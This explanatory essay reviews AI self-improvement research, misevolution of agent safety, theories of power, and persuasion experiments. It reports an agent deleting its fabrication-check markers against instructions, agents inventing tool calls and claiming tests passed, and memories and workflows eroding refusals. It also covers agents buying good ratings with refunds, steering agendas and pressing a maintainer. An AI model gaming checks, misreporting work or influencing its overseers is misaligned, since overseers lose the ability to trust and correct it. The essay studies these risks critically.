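| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

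Without the archive, a bad edit stays in the agent and hampers every later edit, and the system achieved almost nothing. The run in which the starting agent made every edit is a more direct test of self-improvement. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, so at most about 11 points came from improved agents being better at improving themselves. That figure is uncertain because the researchers repeated the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs gave similar results. Repeating the SWE-bench runs would have been expensive, at about $22,000 for the full system and about $10,000 for the run in which the starting agent made every edit.

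### What the system could not change, and how it cheated

The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit its tools, prompts and workflow, but not its language model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for keeping agents in the archive and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions might edit those rules or retrain the model.

Some later systems let the agent change part of its own improvement process. In Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one model plays text-based games, rewrites the scaffold it plays with, and rewrites the strategy it uses to choose and test those changes. The agent cannot change the outermost layer of code, the scoring, or which tasks count as test tasks.

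Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why the scoring should stay out of the agent's reach. Their agent sometimes made up a tool call and its result, and reported that all tests had passed when it had run none. They had the system work on this problem for 150 rounds. To detect invented tool use, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool, and counted a fabrication whenever the markers appeared in the model's own text.

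One descendant got the maximum score of 2.0 after only two edits by removing the code that logged the markers, so the check no longer found anything. It had been explicitly told to leave the markers alone. Another descendant made real progress, for instance by deleting invented tool calls from its output, but scored 1.67. Selecting by score would have favored the one that cheated. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-editing, and they report that cheating was more common when the code was visible.

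For the main SWE-bench run, the researchers gave o1 the benchmark's private tests along with the failure logs, which might have led the system to build in the answers. They read logs and edits and found no sign of this.

### What a benchmark score shows

These are results from 2025, and newer systems score much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists two systems tested on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. One by Wang and colleagues scored 56.7%, and one by Liu and colleagues scored 78.3%, as well as 93.3% on Polyglot. But the systems use different language models, so a higher final score doesn't mean that an agent improved itself more. Measuring self-improvement requires comparing each agent's final score with its own starting score. With only 60 tasks, chance could also move a score by around ten points in either direction.

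SWE-bench scores are weaker evidence of an agent's ability than they used to be. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that the benchmark was probably in language models' training data, so a model may reproduce a memorized repair instead of working it out. This affects the scores themselves more than the gain from self-improvement, since the starting agent and its descendants have the same memorized repairs available, though a better scaffold might also help a model use them. The researchers add that as models improve, simpler scaffolds do well on current coding benchmarks. An agent that gained 30 points from better tools in 2025 might gain fewer with a model that needs less help.

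When an agent is selected for its high score on a set of tasks, that score will also tend to be too high. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. Roughly a third of the apparent gain therefore disappeared on the whole benchmark, even though it included those 50 tasks. Some of the excess was probably luck, and some may have come from features that happened to suit the 50 tasks.

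The improved agent also does more work per task, which complicates the comparison. If each attempt at a task had an independent 20% chance of success and the agent could always recognise a correct answer, allowing three attempts would raise its success rate to 49% without improving any single attempt. Retries help less than this in practice because real attempts tend to fail on the same hard tasks, but Zhang and colleagues report that their better agents cost more to run. Zhou cites a study which found that evolved scaffolds may do no better than the original agent given more computation, and that they can badly overfit the tasks they evolved on.

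### Testing for transfer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to other tasks and models. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2% and close to the score reached by evolving on Polyglot itself. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. They also ran the evolved scaffolds with different language models. On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini added only a little over one point for either of two Claude models. Many of the Polyglot edits therefore seem to have made up for weaknesses particular to o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues count this result as generalisation too.

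All of these tests involve programming, so they give little evidence of whether the agent would be better at other work, such as preparing a tax return. Zhou's experiments on games suggest that such gains can be narrow. Each family of games had its own evolving scaffold, and the model's score rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four families of moderate difficulty. Rewriting the scaffold didn't help on one family based on the dungeon game NetHack, which was too hard for the model. For two easier puzzle games, Zhou held out 20% of the tasks during evolution, and the best scaffolds then solved nearly all of them. Because the held-out tasks came from the same games, this result shows that the scaffolds worked beyond their practice tasks, but not that they would help with anything other than those games.

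To learn how general a gain is, an evaluator should set aside tasks before the agent starts to change, including some from fields it will not practise on. The evaluator can then freeze the improved agent and compare it with the original, giving both the same model and the same budget for each task. The original can use any leftover budget for extra attempts. Removing one stored tool or note at a time from the improved agent will show which changes mattered.

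The evaluator also has to test directly whether the agent has become better at improving itself, for example by giving the old and new versions the same third agent to improve. Zhang and colleagues assume that coding scores reflect this ability because editing oneself is a coding task. They have some support for this, since 51% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit. This support is limited because an edit can leave a child able to edit code without improving it.

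Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so newer work tries to test less. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* scores edits to an agent's code before running them, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) aims, as its title suggests, to do without evaluation runs. However, running fewer tests leaves reviewers with less evidence of what each change did.

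### When improvement makes an agent less safe

Neither coding benchmark measures whether an agent refuses harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this after changes to each of the four parts of an agent's state. They call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution".

In the researchers' best-known experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench three times and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then gave it requests for malicious code, with and without those summaries. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced what the attacker wanted rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the summaries, it neither refused nor succeeded.

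The agent's weights stayed the same throughout, and it had learned from ordinary bug fixes. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience uncritically. When they told this agent to treat its memories only as references and to decide for itself, refusals recovered to 66.9% and attack success fell to 13.1%, but the agent was still well short of where it had started.

In another experiment on memory, researchers wrote 40 cases across customer service, sales, medicine and finance. In each case, a shortcut had earned good ratings in the past but was wrong for the agent's new request. In one, a medical agent whose past patients had liked reassurance told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the memories. Because the researchers designed the histories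 to encourage the shortcut, these rates show how easily memory can mislead an agent, not how often it does so in normal use.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own memory. It behaved well for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and started giving refunds too freely. The agent had improved by its own measure of success, but it had learned to do something close to paying customers for good ratings with the company's money, which is a form of influence. A reviewer who treated the new memory only as self-improvement would miss this.

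Changes to the workflow had a similar effect. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a coding agent's workflow and ended with one that makes three attempts and combines them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The step that combined the attempts tended to select the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful one. The Darwin Gödel Machine had found a similar method, making several attempts and then choosing among them, and it had helped there.

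Models that retrained themselves on data they had generated also became less safe, even when the data contained nothing harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites.

The results for tools show that agents are careless about them, but not that agents become more careless as they improve. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a security-sensitive one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When researchers offered agents software with hidden malicious code, even the most careful model refused only 7.28% of it, though telling that model to check for safety first raised this to 69.0%.

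*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose memories had been seeded with a mixture of correct and misleading entries. The agents answered three rounds of related questions, and in some runs a simulated user praised risky answers and complained about cautious ones. With seeded memories alone, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to about 77% of the questions in every round. Biased feedback raised this to 83% by the third round. So most of the harm came from the planted entries and was there from the start, whereas the agents in the bug-fixing and refund experiments had written the troublesome memories themselves. Xie and colleagues repaired the damage more successfully than Shao and colleagues. When there was no biased feedback, a tool for correcting memories, together with safety instructions, cut this model's share of unsafe answers to 17% by the third round.

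### Who asked for the improvement

In all of these experiments, researchers wanted the agent to improve and built the loop that let it do so. Gong and colleagues use the term *loop closure* for how far a system sets its own tasks, obtains its own feedback, and proposes, selects and keeps changes without outside intervention. The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop was partly closed. It tested and kept edits without human approval, but people had chosen the benchmark and written the rules of the search.

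An agent can also make an unrequested change while making a requested improvement. The researchers had asked the descendant that removed the markers to improve itself, but had told it not to remove them. A reviewer therefore has to compare each change with the instructions, because a general instruction to improve doesn't settle whether a given change was authorised.

Developers also direct AI systems to improve AI on a much larger scale. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents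 the share of research done by AI as one of three things to track, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

This is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure how much faster the research went or how much more capable the next model will be. A Claude model that helps to build its successor also gains nothing itself, unless we count the two as one agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development and that we need evidence from inside the companies. Outsiders have trouble getting that evidence. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of the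 redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Improvement on this scale may matter far more to the world than a coding agent's new editor, but it is weak evidence of what Claude would do on its own, because Anthropic assigned the work. Unrequested improvement would be stronger evidence if the task didn't explain it. An agent that writes a file viewer while fixing a bug probably needed one. If it also saves a password it came across and writes itself a note on how to use it in later jobs, fixing the bug can't explain that, and the reviewer should find out why the agent wanted the password.

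## Why power is often defined as a relation over others

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own tools and workflow without changing what anyone else did. Under a definition common in social psychology and political science, it gained no power, because power exists only between parties. Overbeck (2010) explains in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power* that nobody can hold social power without others to hold it over. If so, self-improvement should worry a reviewer only when it changes the agent's relation to someone else.

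### Measuring the difference one party makes

To explain why A has power only if it can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so anyway. A policeman who orders the traffic to turn when most of it would have gone straight on does have power over the drivers. To measure the difference, Dahl subtracts one probability from another:

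M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power, and the vertical bar means "given that". In one of Dahl's examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the President makes a television appeal for a tax increase and a 0.1 chance if not. M is then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

M depends on what A does as well as on who A is. Dahl supposes that a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor leaves the chance at one in a hundred, so M is 0. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. Dahl therefore wants anyone making a claim about power to name the resource behind it (here the right to fail students), the means of using that resource, and the behaviour it affects. A reviewer who reads "The agent has influence over the maintainer" still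 needs to know how the agent influences the maintainer, and over which decisions.

M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the boy, who would otherwise have stayed at home, goes swimming. The father didn't intend this, and Dahl states that M does not depend on what A intends. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* argues that the phrase "get B to do something" implies a purpose. That may be true of ordinary English, but a reviewer who uses the formula still needs separate evidence of intent. For example, the budget that o3 invented in AI Village could have a large M even though it was probably a mistake.

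A controlled persuasion experiment estimates the same quantity. Suppose researchers randomly choose 1,000 of 2,000 people to receive an AI agent's appeal for a charity. If 400 of those 1,000 people donate, and 100 of the others do, the estimate of M is 0.30. This is an average, so it doesn't show whether the appeal discouraged some people from donating. The estimate would be the same if the appeal persuaded 30 people in every hundred, or if it persuaded 40 and deterred 10 who would otherwise have donated.

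Without an experiment, it is easy to mistake a follower for a leader. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate decisions between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic records of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. By that measure, a senator who took no position in advance, guessed which side would win and voted with it would rank as highly influential. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Similarly, an AI agent whose user accepts nearly every recommendation may be recommending what the user already meant to do.

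Timing can mislead in the other direction. In another of Dahl's examples, the president of a company announces every new policy and the staff comply, but the head of sales proposed each policy first. A reviewer who reads an instruction from a manager should check whether an agent suggested it.

Even accurate values of M can be hard to compare. Dahl could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He saw no general way to decide who had more power, because no single scale combines the number of people, the kind of behaviour and the change in probability. Similarly, an agent that raises the chance of a maintainer approving malicious code by 0.05 may matter more than one that raises each of a hundred shoppers' chance of choosing a particular soap by 0.30.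 M can't be used to decide which matters more, because the formula doesn't include the importance of what B does.

### What a record of decisions leaves out

In 1961, Dahl published a study of who governed New Haven, Connecticut. He measured influence partly by how often people succeeded in starting policies or vetoing those of others. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up. A local commission, the CAC, had neither started nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, which Dahl took as evidence that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose.

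An AI agent could control an agenda without opposing anyone. For example, it might prepare the list of topics for a company's weekly meeting and leave out complaints about its own work. The minutes would show no decision in the agent's favour, because nobody discussed the complaints. A reviewer who thinks to check for this effect can still measure it with the formula. If a complaint has a 0.2 chance of going unheard when a person draws up the list and a 0.9 chance when the agent does, M is 0.7.

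Baldwin defends Dahl on similar grounds. He argues that the critics attacked one of six measures in the New Haven study, and that Dahl's broader concept from 1957 already covered control of the agenda. Steven Lukes, another critic, later granted this but thought the concept too broad to guide research. In practice, a reviewer still has to work out what might have happened otherwise, because a log contains only what happened.

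Lukes added that the powerful can also shape what people want, so that no conflict arises. This makes the baseline harder to find. Suppose a manager at first approves one in five of an agent's purchases without reading them. After a year of reassuring summaries, the manager approves nine in ten unread, with or without a summary. An experimenter who withholds the latest summary will find an M of 0. An experimenter who compares this manager with a similar one who has never worked with the agent will find an M of 0.7.

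The manager may simply have learned that the agent is reliable. *Who's in Charge* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, does not treat deference as a problem unless, for instance, it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. The second condition is particularly hard to test. Steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, put up with polluted air, and Lukes treated this as a possible effect of power. Baldwin objects that this assumes the workers did not have to choose between clean air and their jobs. If they did have to choose, they may have known quite well what they wanted. Before concluding that an agent has shaped the manager's wishes, a reviewer should likewise ask what the manager would have to give up to read every purchase order.

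Power can exist without anyone using it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. An agent that holds the password to everyone's email has a similar kind of power, even if it has never opened a message and an experimenter would find no effect to measure. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, notes that the political theorist Peter Morriss uses the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of seeing power only where someone visibly exercises it. To avoid this mistake, a reviewer has to look at what the agent has permission to do and whether people hold back because of it. For example, staff may stop proposing a cheaper replacement because they expect the agent to obstruct it.

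### Why influence might be the worse kind of act

Power over people need not harm them. In 1974, Lukes defined power as working against the interests of those subject to it, but by 2005 he had accepted that this was wrong. Baldwin reports that Lukes's counterexamples were seat belts, teaching and parenting. Anyone who thinks influence is worse than self-improvement therefore needs a further reason. Two cases that look harmless are useful for testing each reason: openly asking for volunteers to pick up litter and paying a barista a fair wage.

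One reason is that influence can interfere with a person's choice. A lie bypasses the person's judgement, and a threat attaches a penalty to some of the options. *On power and empowerment* (Pratto, 2015) describes coercion as taking over another party's agency as if it were one's own. An agent can't deceive or threaten people merely by learning a skill or writing a tool.

But the volunteer can ignore an honest request, and a job offer gives the barista another option. Neither act bypasses or burdens anyone's choice, at least if the barista can afford to turn the job down. Both acts may still count as power. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* discusses the philosopher Rainer Forst's view that power is the capacity to motivate others to think or do what they otherwise would not have, and an honest argument can do that. So this reason counts heavily against deception and coercion, but not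 against influence in general.

Another reason is that influence can weaken the people who would correct the agent. In the AISI incident, the agent pressed the maintainer who could keep malicious code out of the project. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a slower version of this danger, in which individually reasonable decisions together weaken the institutions through which people challenge AI systems and change their objectives. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to take them back, and the danger the paper describes is losing those ways permanently, not delegation itself.

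The litter volunteers and the barista pass this test too, because neither supervises the agent. The result changes when the agent influences someone who does. If the agent openly asks its operator to drop a weekly review and the operator agrees, there is one less check on the agent, even though nobody lied or made a threat. Similarly, a fair wage creates a conflict of interest if the agent pays it to its own auditor. A reviewer should therefore look closely at any influence the agent has over the people who oversee it, even if that influence is honest.

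The remaining reason is that influence lets an agent use abilities it lacks. Overbeck describes a theory by the social psychologists Simon and Oakes, in which power means recruiting other people's agency to serve the power holder's goals. This fits the litter campaign, where agents without hands relied on volunteers, and it fits the barista equally well. The reason therefore can't separate harmful influence from harmless influence, but it helps show how much an agent could accomplish. A language model that can recruit a locksmith, a lawyer and a driver can get many things done that it could never learn to do by practicing coding.

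### Power as the other side of dependence

Whether the barista's wage is a free offer depends partly on what other jobs there are. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this kind of observation. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objects to calling a person "powerful" without saying over whom, since someone may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and sets it equal to B's dependence on A:

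P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. For example, a builder depends heavily on a lender if the builder badly wants to build a house and no one else will provide the money. Emerson leaves the exact relationship between these quantities to experiment.

The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley proposed a similar account in 1959, in which the less dependent of two parties has the advantage. Overbeck reports that they distinguished control over another person's actions from control over what happens to that person, which they called "fate control". An agent that scores job applications has some fate control over the applicants. The applicants may do nothing differently because of the agent, in which case it would have no power over them by Dahl's formula, even though it affects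 whether they get work.

Dependence usually runs both ways. An accountant has some power over an agent that needs help preparing tax returns, and the agent has some power over the accountant if the accountant needs the fees. Emerson points out that equal dependence doesn't cancel these powers, since two parties who need each other badly can each control much of what the other does.

Now suppose the agent learns enough tax law to prepare the returns alone. It then depends less on the accountant, so the accountant has less power over it. In Dahl's terms, with invented numbers, the agent used to drop a dubious claim 90% of the time if the accountant objected and 10% of the time otherwise, so the accountant's M was 0.8. Now it drops the claim only 20% of the time after an objection and still 10% of the time without one, so M is 0.1.

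So even someone who accepts the relational definition can't assume that every self-improvement is harmless. Many improvements, though, don't change who controls the agent. If an agent learns to correct spelling, it no longer needs to ask a colleague, but nobody was using that need to keep the agent in check. If it learns tax law, engineers can still switch off its computers. A reviewer should find out whom the agent needed before the improvement and whether that person could have stopped the agent.

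Emerson thinks an unequal relation can become more equal in four ways, one of which is for the weaker party to find another source. The weaker party can also come to want less of what the stronger one controls, or give the stronger one a reason to value the relationship more, for instance by granting it status. Finally, weaker parties can join together so that the stronger one has no alternative to them. An agent that can replace any accountant who objects loses little when one does. But if all the accountants refuse to file a return that the client hasn't seen, the agent has to show it to the client, unless it has learned to do without them.

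People can become more dependent on an agent without any effort by the agent. A company may let its bookkeepers go because the agent does their work well, and then find it difficult to refuse what the agent asks for. Emerson observes that the weaker party often adjusts its values to make compliance less painful, which he calls cost reduction. Staff who resented the agent's reporting rules may come to regard them as good practice. The outcome resembles what Lukes described, but it can happen without anyone trying to change what the staff want. The staff remain as dependent as before, so they are still exposed to the agent's next demand.

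### The case for defining power as an ability

Several theorists reject the relational definition. Parietti argues that Dahl's version is circular because it says that A has power if A *can* get B to do something, and "can" just means "has the power to". This point also supports the view that power over others is one kind of ability. Parietti credits Morriss with the clearest statement of this argument and Pitkin with an early form of it, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Pitkin among those who treat "power to" and "power over" as distinct.

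The circularity matters less to a reviewer than to a philosopher, because someone who wants to know whether an appeal changed a vote can calculate M without first defining "can". But the argument does make it harder to claim that only relations over others count as power. If getting a person to open a door and learning to pick its lock are both abilities, we need a reason to call only the first one power.

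Pratto defines power as the possibility of meeting one's goals, which depends on both a party's own capacities and what its surroundings allow. A skilled coding agent in a sealed test environment has little power in this sense, because its skill gives it access to very little. It gains power if someone connects it to the internet, even though it has learned nothing new.

Pratto also finds problems in the relational definitions. If power means getting people to act against their interests, somebody has to decide what those interests are. If it means getting them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, we have to know what they would have done. Comparative theories also have trouble explaining how people with little power can improve their position. She asks how her power compares with that of Montezuma, the Aztec ruler, which is hard to answer if power exists only between parties who deal with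 each other.

These objections leave room for relations to matter, because Pratto's definition includes an agent's surroundings, and other people are a large part of those for most agents. Under that definition, though, a new tool can count as power before anyone else is affected. Vinten (2025), in *Power*, draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that things with the same name need not all have something in common. A reviewer can likewise avoid assuming that all power has a common feature, and record separately what an agent has become able to do, whom it can now influence, and who can still stop it.

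### Measuring power between artificial agents

Researchers who train several agents together have turned the relational idea into a number. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much one agent could cost another with a single hostile move:

power of j over i = U − min U(a)

U is the total reward that agent i can expect if everyone behaves as usual. U(a) is what i can expect if agent j takes action a once and then returns to its usual behavior, and "min" selects the action that is worst for i. The measure excludes harm that j can't avoid causing. If every action available to j makes i lose ten points, j has no power over i by this definition.

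Li and Dennis describe a small game in which an agent can play X or Y. X earns 3 points, but the other player can reduce this to 0. Y earns 2 points whatever the other player does. The other player's power over the agent is therefore 3 if the agent plays X and 0 if it plays Y. The researchers score agents by their reward minus λ (lambda) times the power that others have over them. X is then worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so an agent should choose Y once λ is above 1/3.

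They also tested the idea in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each agent has a distant pot of its own, and they share a closer one. If one agent uses the shared pot and the other its own, they can make nine soups in a game. But a single tomato in a pot of onions ruins the soup, because neither agent can take it out. If each agent keeps to its own pot, they make only eight soups, but neither can spoil the other's.

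| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| Reward minus power, λ = 0.25 | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

These figures are averages over five training runs, with power summed over the whole game. The agents gave up a tenth of their reward and cut their power over each other by about three fifths. In a more dangerous version of the game, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a 100,000-point penalty. Agents trained only for reward had an average power over each other of roughly 140,000 in one direction and 240,000 in the other. The best method brought both figures below 140 and also reduced reward by about a tenth.

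Unlike a log, this measure includes unused power, because it counts the worst that even a perfectly cooperative partner could do. It allows only one hostile move, so it would probably understate the power of an agent like the one in the AISI incident, whose plan took many steps. Calculating it exactly requires a simulator that can return to the same moment to try each action, which is impossible with real people.

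The cooking agents became less vulnerable to each other by relying on each other less, much as the agent that learned tax law stopped needing an accountant. This is useful if the partner may be faulty or hostile. But if the partner is a human supervisor who can refuse to approve a step, an agent trained in this way would treat a refusal as one more move that could reduce its reward, and it would learn to arrange its work so that a refusal reduced its reward only slightly. Developers who want to protect people would have to apply the penalty to the agent's power over people, limiting how much it could harm a person with a hostile move.

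## Measuring influence over people

Researchers who study influence over people can't rerun the same situation with the same person, so they randomly assign people to different groups and compare the results, much as Dahl's formula suggests. Most of these experiments show how much an AI system can influence people when told to. Other experiments test whether a system would try without being told, and the best-known of these involve blackmail.

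### Persuasion on request

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked about political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and which of eight strategies to use. They measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

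The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by 11.8 points on average, and GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5. These are points on the rating scale, so they don't measure how many people changed sides. An effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten, or one person in five moved by fifty and the rest didn't move. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

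*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with several kinds of human persuader to test whether this is more than a skilled person could do. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours, and could win up to £1,000.

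| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. But they still took more than a minute and a half to write a message of about 50 to 60 words, while the AI wrote almost 300 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' original message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37.

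So the AI's advantage came largely from writing relevant material quickly, which is just as useful for drafting a report. An agent can therefore gain influence over people from an ability it acquired for other work. Most of the effect faded, though. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

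### From opinions to actions

Influence, as defined earlier, means changing what people do, and a new opinion may not lead to any action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to another website and entered their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

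The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, or across eight strategies in the second. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. A system that changes few minds may still get sympathisers to act, as when the agents in AI Village found volunteers, who presumably already disliked litter.

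The comparison with human persuaders also measured an action, donating to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

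*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often people chose a sponsored book when picking from five. Random picks would give it 20% of choices. It got 22% and 27% in two comparison conditions, and 61% when a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose it. In this experiment too, the system had been told to influence people. These figures all describe what an AI system can do for someone who wants to persuade, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would do on its own.

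### Persuading people of false things

The same technique can work for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. They compared each person's belief before and after the conversation. They had no control group that talked about something else, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in such groups.

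A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version changed belief by about as much in both directions. Participants trusted AI more after either kind of conversation, and in the first experiment their trust rose more when the model had argued for the theory.

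When the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points when promoting a theory but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. The increase was smaller partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. In the other conversations, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which a reviewer who checks only whether each statement is true will miss. Luna, the shop agent, similarly left job applicants to assume that a human was hiring.

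Three newer models promoted the theories even more effectively. Belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The influence a person can gain by using a model therefore depends on whether the model complies as well as on how persuasive it is.

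The experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because a second conversation corrected the model's false claims soon afterwards. In the first experiment, this correction left people about six points less convinced of the theory than at the start.

Models can also make false claims without being told to. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, since telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer chatbot made almost three times as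 many claims per message as the average in those experiments, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. Better models may therefore become more persuasive without becoming less truthful, and honest persuasion would then make up more of what reviewers have to judge.

### Does general ability bring influence with it?

If models become more persuasive just by becoming more capable, self-improvement will often increase influence too. The 2025 experiments provide the best evidence on this because the models' scale (the computation used to train them) varied by more than four orders of magnitude. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the version that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science*, also gives the starting point for each gain.

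| Change | Gain, in points | Starting effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training (forecast) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A later release of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, leading commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Telling the model to use information, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 | 8.3 |
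| Adapting the argument to the individual | 0.4 | 8.5 |

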